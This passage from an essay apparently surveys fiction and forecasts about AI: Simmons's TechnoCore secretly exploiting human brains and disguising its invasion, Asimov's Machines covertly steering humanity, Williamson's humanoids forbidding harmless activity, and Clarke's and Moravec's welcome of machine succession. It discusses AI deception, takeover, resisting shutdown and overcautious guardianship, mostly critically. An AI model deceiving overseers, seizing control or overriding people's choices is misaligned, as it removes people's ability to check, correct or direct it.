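The Core's AIs broke with humanity peacefully. They stopped taking orders but remained allies of the Hegemony. They advise its leaders, run its information networks and maintain the farcasters, doorways that carry a person instantly from one planet to another. Palmer (1999) notes in *Galactic Empires and the Contemporary Extravaganza* that rich people own houses with every room on a different world, and that work has all but vanished from human life because machines do it out of sight.

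*Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words* (Otero i Besolí, 2024) describes the Core as a "hivemind" that controls most aspects of the Hegemony. The Core does have that control, but its members plot against one another, so "hivemind" is a poor word for it.

No human understands how the farcasters work or knows where the Core is. In the second novel, the Core turns out to live inside the farcaster network that people use to commute, in what SF Encyclopedia's *Simmons, Dan* calls the network's "quantum-level interstices".

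The Core has also been using people's brains without their knowledge or consent. As Palmer describes it, people think of the Core as their servant because it calculates and remembers for them, but it has been treating their brains like circuits in a computer.

Much of this computing serves the Core's largest project, building an Ultimate Intelligence that would know everything. According to Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore*, the AIs can already predict 98.9995 per cent of human events up to two hundred years ahead. They still miss about one event in a hundred, and a government can easily make a hundred decisions in a month. The events they cannot predict bother them, and the planet Hyperion accounts for a large part of these.

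The project brings I. J. Good's intelligence explosion into the story, along with his point that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. Simmons took the same problem from Keats, whose unfinished poems about Hyperion describe the old Greek gods giving way to new ones. People may have to give way to the Core, which would then have to give way to the mind it is building. Simmons opened *The Fall of Hyperion* with Norbert Wiener's question, from *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), of whether a creator can play a significant game with its own creature. Wiener was thinking partly of the checkers program that had beaten its programmer.

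### What the three factions want

The AIs disagree about people and about their own replacement. Webb (2019), in *The Hyperion Cantos by Dan Simmons*, identifies three factions:

- The Stables want to go on living alongside humanity.
- The Volatiles want to get rid of it. They think people have stopped being useful and have become a threat.
- The Ultimates care about the Ultimate Intelligence. Webb describes them as ready to make way for a new order by negotiation.

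Shmoop describes the Ultimates differently, as AIs that are indifferent to people and only want to know everything. Both descriptions can be true, because an Ultimate can be willing to step aside for a greater mind without caring what that mind does to humanity. SF Encyclopedia lists only two factions, one that thinks the universe needs disorder and one that thinks it needs order, but the three names come from the novels.

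The factions only partly match the categories of benign, hostile and indifferent machines. The Volatiles are hostile, though their reasons are unemotional. The Stables are harder to call benign. They want people to survive, but they defend the existing form of coexistence, in which the Core secretly uses human brains. According to Webb, they also made the Keats cybrids as bait.

In the far future of the novels, humanity gives rise to a godlike Ultimate Intelligence, which goes to war with the machines' version. Empathy, one part of the human intelligence, has fled back in time to escape the war. According to Webb, the AIs made the Shrike out of the worst nightmares of billions of people, hoping that its victims' agony would lure Empathy out of hiding. Simmons leaves the Shrike's origins less clear than this, but if Webb is right, the machines torture people because the pain is useful to them,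 not out of hatred.

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly for as long as they needed them. Simmons's Core does need people. That gives the Stables a reason to keep them alive, much as a farmer keeps cattle, but no reason to ask their permission or tell them the truth.

### Power without open war

For most of the two novels, the Core has no need to conquer anyone because it already runs the transport, carries the messages and advises the government. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, the Core's representative tells Meina Gladstone, the head of the Hegemony, that declaring war on the AIs would be like attacking one's own car after hearing about a road accident. She answers that her grandfather once shot a car that wouldn't start. The comparison is flattering to people because it treats the Core as their property, but it is false. Unlike a car, the Core lives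 in the transport network and has opinions about the people who use it.

When the Core attacks, it disguises its fleets as those of the Ousters, the Hegemony's human enemies, who have altered their bodies to live in space. These fleets begin to overrun the Hegemony's worlds while most of its navy is away defending Hyperion. The Core then offers the Hegemony a weapon that kills people over enormous distances, supposedly for use against the invaders.

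Gladstone learns the truth from three sources, none of them the Core's official advisers. The Ousters tell an envoy that they are attacking only Hyperion. A naval officer sends a recording of an autopsy in which a supposed Ouster's body consumes itself, as cybrids' bodies do. Joseph Severn, a second cybrid of Keats who was made by the Core but has defected from it, tells her in a dream where the Core is located.

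The argument from dependence has four steps. A machine society offers a service that people cannot build or understand. People arrange their lives around it. The machines can then harm people without fighting, by misusing the service or withdrawing it. Because people also rely on the machines for information, they may not find out that anything is wrong.

Dependence becomes dangerous in Simmons's story because the supplier has aims of its own and no rival, and nobody can check what it is doing. A fair objection to the second and third steps is that most people already depend on power grids and medicines they could not explain, without being anyone's slaves. But a power grid has no aims, and medicines come from many competing firms that outsiders can inspect. The Hegemony would have been much safer if the Core had lacked aims of its own, had a rival, or been open to inspection. Even a poor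 human-built substitute for the farcasters, kept in working order, would have weakened the Core's hold.

### The price of leaving late

Gladstone orders her forces to destroy the farcaster network. The worlds of the Hegemony lose contact with each other within moments, and riots follow. *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (8)* (Chachra, 2024) describes families who said goodbye in the morning, expecting to meet at dinner, and are now light-years apart, separated by months or years of travel. Gladstone goes out to a mob and lets it kill her, partly as a penance.

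Palmer instead writes that the portals broke down because the Core had turned on its human masters. The betrayal did lead to the collapse, but Palmer leaves out Gladstone's decision to cut the network herself, knowing how it would harm the people who depended on it.

Chachra is an engineer and an immigrant whose family and friends live in many countries. She compares the farcaster shutdown to March 2020, when air travel all but stopped and she did not board a plane for fifteen months. Unlike air travel, the farcasters never came back. She also recalls the ocean planet Maui-Covenant, whose people rebelled against joining the network and lost. After the portals opened, tourists and extractive industry ruined the islands.

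Sensible people could end up in Gladstone's position, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that by staying in the network, humanity would lose 100 units if the Core is hostile and nothing if it isn't. The expected loss from staying is then 100 times the probability that the Core is hostile. The loss from leaving grows as people come to rely on the network, and evidence against the Core arrives slowly.

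| Stage | Chance that the Core is hostile | Expected loss from staying | Cost of leaving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the network opens | 2% | 2 | 5 | Stay |
| After generations of use | 30% | 30 | 40 | Stay |
| During the invasion | 90% | 90 | 80 | Leave |

Staying is the less harmful choice until the very end, when humanity loses 80 by leaving, though it would once have lost only 5. Even with foresight, leaving at the start would not have been justified, because a 2 per cent chance of losing 80 later is an expected loss of only 1.6, which is less than 5. But suppose that keeping enough ordinary starships in service would have cut the loss in a late exit from 80 to 30. At a 2 per cent chance, that reduction of 50 is worth 1 at the outset, so the Hegemony should have been willing to give up as much as 1 to keep the ships.

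The Hegemony had some protection of this kind because human scientists had invented their own faster-than-light drive. After the network fell, people could still travel between the worlds, though slowly and in small numbers. Without the drive, Gladstone's order would have meant almost certain death for people on any planet that could not feed itself.

### Whether divided machines are safer

Johnny and Severn, the Keats cybrids, both side with humanity against the Core that made them. Webb remarks that they turn down godhood because they identify with people. Their choice illustrates the most hopeful part of the argument from divided interests. If machine minds disagree, some may warn people, bargain with them or obstruct the others. A single machine leaves people without these options. HAL's twin on Earth could report HAL's mistake, but nobody on the ship could ask it for help.

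The same division can also make things worse, because extra minds protect people only if they can block one another's attacks. Suppose three independent machine minds each have a 10 per cent chance of wanting people dead. If any one of them can attack alone, the danger comes from the chance that at least one wants to, which is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, far worse than with a single machine. If an attack needs the consent of all three, the chance falls to 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

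In *The Fall of Hyperion*, the Stables want humanity to survive but can't, or don't, stop the invasion. In one possible future, a faction's victory fills underground labyrinths with human corpses. Machines that share an origin may not be independent either, and even opposed factions can have an interest in keeping the same secret. The Stables and the Volatiles disagree about whether to keep people, but neither faction thinks people should know that their brains are being used.

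Earlier fiction had mostly imagined a single machine ruler, even where the plot began with several computers. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the United States gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and insists on being linked to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. The machines merge into one mind, which takes over the world and promises to end war. Good had joked about much the same merger in 1962. AM, in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), also grew out of rival countries' war computers. It hates its makers for giving it a mind and nothing to do with it, so it has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Skynet, in the film *The Terminator* (1984), is an American defence network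 that decides to exterminate humanity as soon as it becomes aware. The 1991 sequel adds that people had tried to switch it off.

All three machines got their power from weapons that people handed them, and their victims know who the enemy is. The Core became powerful by being useful, and nearly all of the Hegemony's citizens blame the Ousters instead. AM tortures people for revenge, whereas the Core, on Webb's reading, tortures them to catch a god. Colossus is the closest of the three to the Stables, since it wants to keep people alive and manage them, but it announces its terms to the whole world.

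Simmons knew Ellison's work firsthand. Ellison found Simmons's first published story in a pile of submissions at a writing seminar he taught, and according to parallelprogrammer, in *Hyperion, Dan Simmons, And Life*, the story had him in tears by the end. AM may therefore have influenced the Core, though the two have little in common beyond cruelty on a grand scale.

### From rebel servants to parasites

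Webb ends her summary of the first two novels with the destruction of the Core. In the sequels, however, the Core has survived the loss of the network, and in *Endymion* it has found another way to reach human brains.

The new device is the cruciform, a cross-shaped organism that grows into its wearer's body and resurrects the wearer after death. A revived Catholic Church, with a government called the Pax, rules human space by controlling who receives one. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Rise of Endymion*, the Core supplies the cruciforms, and in return the Pax declares a holy war on the Ousters, whom the Core considers a threat. The wearers do not know that the cruciform also lets the Core use their brains, as the farcasters once did.

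This makes Gladstone's sacrifice look much less successful. SF Encyclopedia calls the destruction of the network a "gimmick" in light of the later books. That is harsh, since the destruction stopped the invasion and gave people nearly three centuries. But she removed instant travel without removing the reason people had wanted it or the Core's need for brains, and the cruciform, a more attractive service, took its place. The cruciform is also harder to give up, because doing so means accepting one's own death. Aenea, the daughter of Lamia and Johnny and the heroine of the later novels, offers people a way to get rid of it by drinking a little of her blood. Each person can decide whether to do this, whereas Gladstone decided for everybody.

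In *The Rise of Endymion*, Aenea also gives the Core a new history, tracing it to small self-copying programs of the kind that the biologist Thomas Ray bred in a computer around 1990. The first program in Ray's experiment, Tierra, was 80 instructions long and did nothing but copy itself. Copying errors produced variants, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. Soon a parasite of only 45 instructions appeared, which nobody had designed. It had lost its copying code and reproduced by running its neighbours' code instead. It spread because it was shorter and therefore quicker to copy, but it could not exist without hosts. Other programs then evolved resistance, and some evolved ways to exploit the parasites.

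If the Core descends from creatures like these, it exploits people because its ancestors survived by exploiting their neighbours. No one had to give it a bad order, as HAL's superiors did, or make it suffer like Čapek's Robots. This explanation will appeal to anyone who doubts that machines would feel hatred, but it depends heavily on the kind of selection. Tierra's programs had only to copy themselves, whereas Butler's machines survived by being useful to their owners. A breeder who discards every harmful variant will get different results from someone who leaves programs to evolve unattended. Even in Tierra, some programs came to depend on one another's help.

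Simmons took much of this from *Out of Control* (1994) by Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*. Durham, who interviewed Kelly for *Times Higher Education*, called the book "a rambling 600-page brain-dump" about artificial life, self-organising systems and much else. Simmons acknowledged it at the front of *The Rise of Endymion* and later recommended it as the best discussion of people's relations with their autonomous creations. Kelly's book can't have shaped the original Core, because it appeared four years after *The Fall of Hyperion*. Simmons had already invented the farcasters, the factions and the borrowed brains, and he added the evolutionary explanation later.

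In BookPage's *World-class maker of worlds* (1997), an interviewer asked Simmons whether the futures of religion and technology in the four novels were a sort of prophecy, and he answered that he did not believe in prophecy and that the books were a story, "a development of ideas". He said artificial life intrigued him "more than just intelligence", and he described a new form of life that evolves within the world's data networks and comes into "living relation with humanity". He connected this with Keats's theme of one power giving way to another.

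That helps to explain why so little in the novels depends on how intelligent the Core is. Good and Vinge began with a machine that outthinks people and asked what would follow. Simmons was more interested in how two kinds of living thing share a world, and living things can be partners, parasites or competitors whatever their intelligence. He also criticized human rulers, telling BookPage that the Church in the novels was about what happens when religion and power go together, because controlling others almost always corrupts people. The Core could not have ruled through the cruciform without a human institution that wanted the same control.

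### What readers have made of the Core

Simmons died in Longmont, Colorado, on 21 February 2026, aged 77. By then people were using AI every day, and some who wrote about him called the novels prescient. Parallelprogrammer wrote that people widely cited *Hyperion* as a prescient take on artificial intelligence, "with even members of Congress weighing in", but did not name any of those members. Other tributes did not discuss AI. The obituary *Hyperion author Dan Simmons dies from stroke at 77* (2026) calls *Hyperion* possibly the greatest science fiction novel of all time. It dwells on the priest's tale and a father's love for his daughter, but does not mention the Core.

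Programmers discussed Simmons's death in throw0101a's thread *Dan Simmons, author of Hyperion, has died*, on a copy of the technology forum Hacker News. Most of the comments are about his horror novels, his use of religion, or how much of the series to read. One commenter, melecas, wrote that the Core's use of human minds as "unwitting processing nodes" for a problem nobody could tell them about "reads differently every few years", and found 2026 a strange time to reread it. Replies discussed the film *The Matrix*, in which machines use people as batteries, and several readers thought using them as computers would have made more sense. Others pointed out that the idea had appeared before *Hyperion*, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and *The Sirens of Titan*.

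In May 2026, after Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical that deals with AI, Saunders made a more ambitious claim in *AIPolitics 17.5*. He argued that Simmons had foreseen a Catholic Church that would judge what AI means for human dignity. He thought both the novels and the encyclical drew on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who believed that consciousness was evolving towards union with God. Saunders also reported that the novels kept coming up in discussions of the encyclical. One meme paired the cover of *Hyperion* with Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, at the Vatican.

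Teilhard clearly influenced the novels, in which he becomes a saint. The rest of the comparison is weaker. Simmons's Church makes a secret bargain with the AIs and depends on their technology, so it is a poor model of independent moral judgement. Saunders also says the novels treat AI as a continuation of human consciousness, but the later books make the Core a parasite on it. Simmons had also told BookPage that his picture of the Church was not a prediction.

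*Tietoisuuden virtausta kvasihavainnoituvissa Gibson-matriiseissa* (Ahonen, 2022), a Finnish master's thesis, studies the Core's AIs alongside those of earlier science fiction. But Otero i Besolí found that most academic work on the novels concerns their debts to Chaucer and Keats or their mixture of genres.

There is little evidence that the series influenced AI researchers. A forum thread shows that programmers have read it, and a meme about Olah shows that its maker had read it, but not that Olah had. Memos and recorded recollections document Kubrick's dealings with Minsky, Good and IBM, but nothing comparable connects Simmons with a laboratory or a research programme. His arguments about dependence and divided machines may still be good, but researchers could easily have reached them without reading the books.

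## Machines as guardians or successors: Asimov, Banks, Clarke and Moravec

HAL and the TechnoCore turn on the people who depend on them. Other writers also thought machines would outgrow humanity, but that people might benefit, or would at least have little reason to object. The novelists Isaac Asimov and Iain M. Banks imagined machines as guardians that run the world on people's behalf. Arthur C. Clarke, who had helped create HAL, and the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machines as humanity's successors.

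### Asimov's safety features

Asimov was about 20 when he began writing robot stories, and he was already tired of robots that destroy their makers. He called the fear behind such plots the "Frankenstein complex". Knives have hilts, he pointed out, and pressure cookers have safety valves, so he expected engineers to take similar care with robots. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes his description of his own robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". (Roger Clarke, a computing consultant, should not be confused with the novelist.)

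With the magazine editor John W. Campbell, Asimov worked out three laws that the manufacturers in his stories build into every robot's brain:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other laws.

In HAL's place, a robot bound by Asimov's laws would have told the astronauts the secret rather than let anyone die to protect it. It would also have put its own survival last.

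In the stories, though, the laws behave less like a strict ranking than like forces of varying strength. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury is sent to fetch selenium from a pool with danger nearby. Its owners give the order casually, and its makers have strengthened the Third Law because the robot was expensive. If the order pulled the robot forward with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushed it back with a strength of 100/r at r metres, the two would balance at 25 metres. The robot would advance when further away and retreat when closer, so it would circle the pool at that distance indefinitely. An urgent order with a strength of 20 would have brought it to within 5 metres. Like HAL, the robot has conflicting goals, but the conflict leaves it stuck rather than leading it to kill. One of the men finally breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, because the First Law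 overrides the other two.

Roger Clarke treats Asimov's stories as tests of a design and finds problems throughout. A murderer has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it, and neither knows that it is poisoning anyone. A mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep rushing in to rescue people whose work exposes them to brief, harmless doses of radiation, so managers order some robots without the rule against letting humans come to harm. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

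Asimov readily admitted that he needed ambiguity in the Three Laws to have something to write about, so his stories are poor evidence that the laws could make a robot safe. They better support his complaint about Frankenstein, because his robots fail for reasons an engineer can find rather than out of resentment.

### Machines that run the economy

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines manage the world's economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small things start to go wrong. A steel company produces too much, a canal falls behind schedule, and some workers lose their jobs. The head of the world government, Stephen Byerley, suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their instructions in order to discredit them. He consults Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds.

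Calvin concludes that the Machines know about the disobedience and allow for it in their calculations. They are causing the small losses themselves, to ease their opponents out of positions of influence. They reason that humanity would suffer without them, so they must protect themselves while doing as little harm to individuals as possible. They don't tell anyone what future they are steering towards, since knowing might make people unhappy. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks that people never controlled their future anyway, and that the Machines will guide it better than wars and economic forces did.

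The Machines make deliberate errors and choose the victims for their opinions. Roger Clarke reads these errors too gently when he says they are meant to make people think that the Machines are fallible and that humans still have a role.

If Calvin is right, the Machines are benign, but Byerley has no way to check. Meina Gladstone is in much the same position early in *The Fall of Hyperion*. Both lead governments that rely on machines whose reasoning they can't follow, and both see only small signs that something is odd. For a long time, a leader in either position would be unable to tell whether the machines wanted to use people, as Gladstone's do, or look after them, as Byerley's do.

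Asimov made the Machines' reasoning explicit in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), in which robots work out a "Zeroth Law" that takes priority over the Three Laws of Robotics. Under this law, a robot must not harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm, so it may harm a person if that is necessary to protect humanity. A human character objects that one can point to an injured person but not to humanity.

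Asimov's robots mostly compare harms by counting the people affected, which also causes a problem when the outcomes are uncertain. If a robot multiplies lives by probabilities, it should kill one innocent person whenever the chance that this saves a population of N is greater than 1/N. For eight billion people, a chance of one in a billion would be more than enough. Neither a robot nor anyone checking its work could estimate such small chances reliably.

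In Asimov's *Robots and Empire*, the robot Giskard lets a plot go ahead that will slowly make Earth radioactive, because he thinks this will drive people to settle the galaxy. He can't be certain he is right, and the doubt destroys him. A more confident guardian would have survived and gone on making such decisions. Roger Clarke observes that Asimov still ended up with a robot takeover, which differed from those in older stories only in that the robots didn't need force.

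### Perfect protection in "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson had already made the case against machine guardians in his story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots called humanoids arrive in an American town and offer their services. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They cook, clean, drive and build better than any person. They also take away kitchen knives and tools, forbid people to drive, and fit doors that only humanoids can open. A girl gives up the violin because she will never play as well as the humanoids do.

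The humanoids are honest and work as designed. Suppose a bicycle ride is worth 10 to a person and carries an expected harm of 0.1. The person will want to ride because the benefit exceeds the harm. The humanoids ignore the benefit and compare the harm from riding with the harm from sitting still, which is zero, so they forbid the ride. Any machine that follows this rule and can foresee even very small risks will end up forbidding nearly everything. Asimov's First Law contains the same danger because it forbids robots to stand by while a human comes to harm, which is why his radiation workers found their robots such a nuisance.

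Sledge invented the humanoids after a war in which his own discoveries had devastated his planet. He did not trust people to leave the directive alone, so he made sure that nobody, including himself, could change it, and he has regretted this ever since. When he tries to destroy the humanoids' central computer from a distance, he fails, and they operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful and no longer wants to stop them. His landlord, Underhill, sees this and quickly assures the humanoids that he is happy too.

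Underhill's lie exposes another fault in the design. The humanoids treat unhappiness as a medical problem, so unhappy people have good reason to hide it. The better the humanoids enforce contentment, the less they can learn about whether people are content. Even a guardian that cared about freedom would make mistakes if people had the same reason to hide their unhappiness from it.

### Why Banks's Minds keep people

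Banks began publishing novels about the Culture in 1987, and some founders of technology companies have since named them as an inspiration. The Culture is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people, scattered through the galaxy. Its Minds, immensely powerful AIs, run the starships and many of the artificial worlds. Nobody has to work, and most people live for three and a half to four centuries. Banks wrote *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), which Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup that August at Banks's request.

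The ships have no practical use for people, whose status on board is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Banks never gave one clear reason why the Minds put up with them. He accepted that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, but he thought it quite possible that they would help further the aims of the civilisation they came from, and that the design of their software could make this more likely. In the Culture, AIs design other AIs within broad limits. A new one must want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and it must find its existence rewarding. Such a mind would prefer a varied galaxy to a uniform one, and would consider a machine that turned the universe into copies of itself mad and, worse, boring.

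The argument from curiosity explains why a Mind wouldn't wipe out life everywhere, but not why it would keep trillions of people safe and comfortable. A merely curious observer might find people more interesting in trouble, so the kindness has to come from the shared aims and the design limits.

Banks's figures suggest another reason, although he did not draw this conclusion from them. Looking after humanity takes so little of the Minds' resources that even a mild fondness for people would be enough, though complete indifference would not. Most of his people live on Orbitals, rings about ten million kilometres in circumference. He reckoned that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 of them, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people. Thirty trillion people would then fill 600 Orbitals, using 40 per cent of the matter in one Earth-sized planet.

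People in the Culture may take risks, leave for another civilisation, refuse medical immortality and die. When the Culture voted to go to war, the ships and habitats that disagreed left. Nearly everyone has glands that produce mood-altering drugs on demand, and Banks argued that if most people chose to spend their lives in a stupor, the Culture would know that something was wrong with reality and would try to improve it. The Culture can learn from its people's unhappiness because it leaves them free to show it, whereas Williamson's humanoids would have responded by giving them more drugs.

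This freedom still depends on the Minds' good will. Every citizen, human or machine, has one vote, but Banks admitted that the most arrogant ships may only "pretend to listen" to their passengers. Machines carry out and monitor most decisions. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Minds as governing the worlds people live in. A critic quoted in Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* says that the Minds are the protagonists of *Excession* (1996) and that the plot goes on over the humans' heads.

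Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, complains in *Amputation of Destiny* that "the problem with the Culture is the Minds". He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. The children could have led the armies themselves, but what they do matters less with Aslan there. Banks seems to have shared some of this concern. He wrote that people hate to feel useless, and he created Contact, an organisation that helps less fortunate civilisations, so that the Culture's citizens could feel "vicariously useful". This is better than idleness, but only a tiny share of the population does the helping.

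### Clarke's hopes for machine minds

Clarke had welcomed intelligent machines years before he met Kubrick. In an essay published in *Playboy* in July 1961 and then in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he argued that tools had turned apes into human beings and so ended the apes' importance, and that the thinking machine was a new kind of tool that would succeed humanity. He revised the book several times. In the 1999 edition (long extracts in Arsov 2025, *Quotes*), he called the idea that intelligent machines must be hostile too absurd to be worth refuting. He was almost tempted to say that only unintelligent machines could be malevolent, and gave the outboard motor as an example. He argued that greater intelligence would bring greater cooperativeness, and implied that if people and machines ever went to war, people would start it.

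In September 1964, the year he and Kubrick began work on the script of *2001*, Clarke told BBC viewers that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future would be machines. Scroll's *What writer Arthur C Clarke predicted about artificial intelligence 59 years ago* (2023) reproduces the clip. The novel includes this hope as well as HAL. Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction* cites a passage where Clarke supposes that artificial body parts will one day lead people to discard flesh and blood altogether. The aliens who guide humanity in the novel have already done this, first moving their minds into machines and later giving up the machines too.

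Clarke's fullest treatment of the subject, *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), came out in *Playboy* in December, eight months after the film. He expected machines to start improving themselves as soon as they became intelligent, in generations that might last only a few months. The result would be a "mental explosion", an idea he took from I. J. Good. He also quoted Good's line about the last invention people need ever make, but left out the condition that the machine be docile. Dwelling on the word "need", he wrote that people had always lived by necessity and that machines would force them to think about what life was for.

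Clarke did notice the danger. Good had written that building such a machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals, "and look what's happened to them". He didn't pursue the point further and turned to what people would do all day.

He thought that average and even superior abilities would become unsaleable before the late 21st century, so societies would have to organise around "full unemployment". Gardeners, fishermen and handymen would keep their jobs longest, because their work needs dexterity and no two tasks are the same, but specially bred apes would probably take over even those. Everyone would receive a basic income from birth. Boredom would replace war and hunger as the great enemy, and education would be the best protection against it. He conceded that superior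 minds in the background would discourage people in some sports and arts, as the humanoids discourage Williamson's young violinist. In others, he thought, the machines could push people to improve. When all the grandmasters were computers, people would hold separate competitions and play better chess among themselves.

Clarke then asked how many people would be best in an automated world run by machines. He remarked that zero was a possible answer, though hardly a trivial one for humans. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had told him that there was no point in having more people than one could get to know in a lifetime. Clarke put that number at 10,000 to 100,000. After adding a generous allowance for wastage and special talents, he saw no need for more than a million people, at a time when the world held more than three billion.

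A fall of that size would not require anyone to die early. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half as large as the one before, and 3.5 billion people would fall to under a million in about twelve generations, or roughly three centuries. But Clarke added that if the machines regarded a larger population as an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150. He hoped that "such drastic measures will not be necessary". He was probably joking, but Fehlinger (2001), in *A Wicked Remark from Arthur C. Clarke*, still remembered the remark more than thirty years later and doubted that his own IQ would have spared him. Clarke was serious about the small population, and in a talk that Caltech's magazine printed around 1970, he again said that he hoped humanity would settle at a small fraction of its size.

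Near the end of the Playboy essay, he describes a world where people are rare and mostly nomadic, and much of the land has gone back to wilderness. The machines have a culture of their own in the deep sea or in orbit. The two societies deal with each other constantly but lightly, and there are "no areas of conflict". He compares humanity's position to that of the Amish, who keep to older ways inside a modern country and prosper. He expects the arrangement to last for many centuries at least.

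The comparison with the Amish is weaker than it looks. The Amish can own land, vote and go to court only as long as their neighbours recognise their rights, and those neighbours are human beings with much the same needs and feelings. Clarke said his machines would be alien, and he expected their goals to become incomprehensible in the long run.

Clarke saw two possible outcomes. The machines might leave for the stars, and people would be unhappy to find themselves running the solar system and their own affairs again. Or it might end as in a short story by Fredric Brown, in which people ask a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer makes sure that they no longer control its power supply, then answers, "Now there is." Clarke called this "an echo from the future". He concluded that humanity's role was perhaps to create God rather than to worship him, and that its work would then be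 done and it would be time to play.

Clarke retold Brown's story without the killing, even though he had just helped to make a similar scene famous in *2001*, in which HAL kills people because they mean to switch it off. In Brown's version, when the man who asked the question hears the answer, he jumps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

Clarke was very hopeful about how machines would treat people. HAL was no exception, because Clarke blamed its behaviour on the officials who made it lie. He was much less hopeful that people would continue to matter, but he did not greatly mind, so his optimism offers limited reassurance to anyone who does.

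### Moravec's mind children

Moravec, who ran a mobile-robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, treated machine succession as a research forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted and welcomed a future in which cultural change sweeps humanity aside, leaving it "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

Moravec based his argument on two kinds of inheritance. Genes pass from parents to children, while culture passes from mind to mind through speech, books and, lately, machines. Culture changes far faster than genes and already holds much more information, but it still needs human bodies to carry it. Robots that could maintain, copy and improve themselves would remove that need. In his essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) called such machines "the children of our minds" because they would grow up among people, learn their skills and share their goals.

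In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) used the retina, the best-understood large circuit in the human nervous system, to estimate when an affordable computer would match the brain. He calculated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work. He took the whole brain to be about 10,000 times as demanding, which gives ten trillion instructions a second. That was a million times the power of a typical desk computer, but the price of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so an affordable machine would reach that power in forty years.

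The calculation covers only hardware, and the factor of 10,000 is a compromise between two very different ways of scaling up from the retina. *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), a reader's report for the publisher apparently written by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, recommended the book but asked for it to be franker about its wishful thinking. It did not object to the replacement of humanity. Ten years after *Mind Children* came out, Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, still expected humanlike machines in forty years, though on computers costing a tenth as much. He suspected that his dates were too early for near-term developments and too late for distant ones.

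In Moravec's 1991 essay, robots eventually run the companies and do the research. Industry moves into space, where resources are more plentiful, and Earth becomes a nature preserve that the machines subsidise. "Meek humans would inherit the earth", while the machines would expand into the rest of the universe. An Ars Electronica summary of his ideas called this a "horror scenario", but it is close to the future Clarke had looked forward to, and it leaves room for more humans.

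But the preserve may not last. *Superhumanism*, Platt's (1995) profile of Moravec, reports that he expected the robots' civilisation in space to subsume Earth eventually and considered this desirable as well as inevitable.

### Whether replacement harms anyone

The obvious objection to succession is that it harms the people whom the machines replace. Moravec answered only a mild version of this objection. He admitted that life on the preserve might seem pointless if people could only stare at their brilliant descendants, who would describe their discoveries in baby talk. He replied that individuals could join their descendants by letting a robot surgeon transfer their minds to a computer, which is one form of the merger that Kurzweil expects. This would help people who accept the operation, provided that the mind in the computer really is theirs, but those who refuse would remain on a preserve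 that belongs to somebody else.

His comparison with children is a better argument. Parents rarely feel wronged when their children outdo and outlive them. If people had long, good lives and chose to have fewer children while the machines flourished, it would be hard to name a victim, since people who are never born cannot suffer. Those still alive might still lose something, because many care about their language, religion or family continuing after they die. But children do not normally take their parents' home away, and Moravec's words, such as "usurped", suggest something rougher than growing old among successful offspring. Whether succession does harm depends largely on which of the two it resembles.

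Clarke added that nobody lives for ever, so nobody should expect the species to be immortal. That is true, but it does not justify hastening the species' end, just as the fact that everyone dies does not justify murder.

Both men also assumed that something valuable would carry on. Moravec expected machines to share human goals, but he also expected them to develop their own purposes and design still cleverer successors. If each generation kept 95 per cent of the previous one's values, only about 36 per cent of the original values would remain after twenty generations. Human values change too, and few people would want their descendants to keep every opinion held today. A lack of consciousness would be a more serious problem. Moravec believed that robots would become conscious, whereas George Eliot's narrator had imagined machines that outlast humanity and feel nothing. If Eliot's version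 came true, nobody would be there to enjoy the inheritance, and the comparison with children would fail completely.

Moravec sometimes wrote as though people had no choice about being replaced by machines, because genes would lose an evolutionary race. Yet he ended *Mind Children* by saying that evolution is blind and that people have partial sight, which they can use to guide it. If so, people can also delay their replacement until they know whether the machines would be conscious and what the machines would want.

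## Kurzweil: people and machines merge

Moravec imagined a robot surgeon for people who wanted to join their machine successors, and Ray Kurzweil made joining the machines central to his forecast. He expects people to merge with AI step by step, so that machines never have to replace them. Kurzweil, who built a reading machine for the blind and later sold speech-recognition software, argues from measured trends rather than through fiction.

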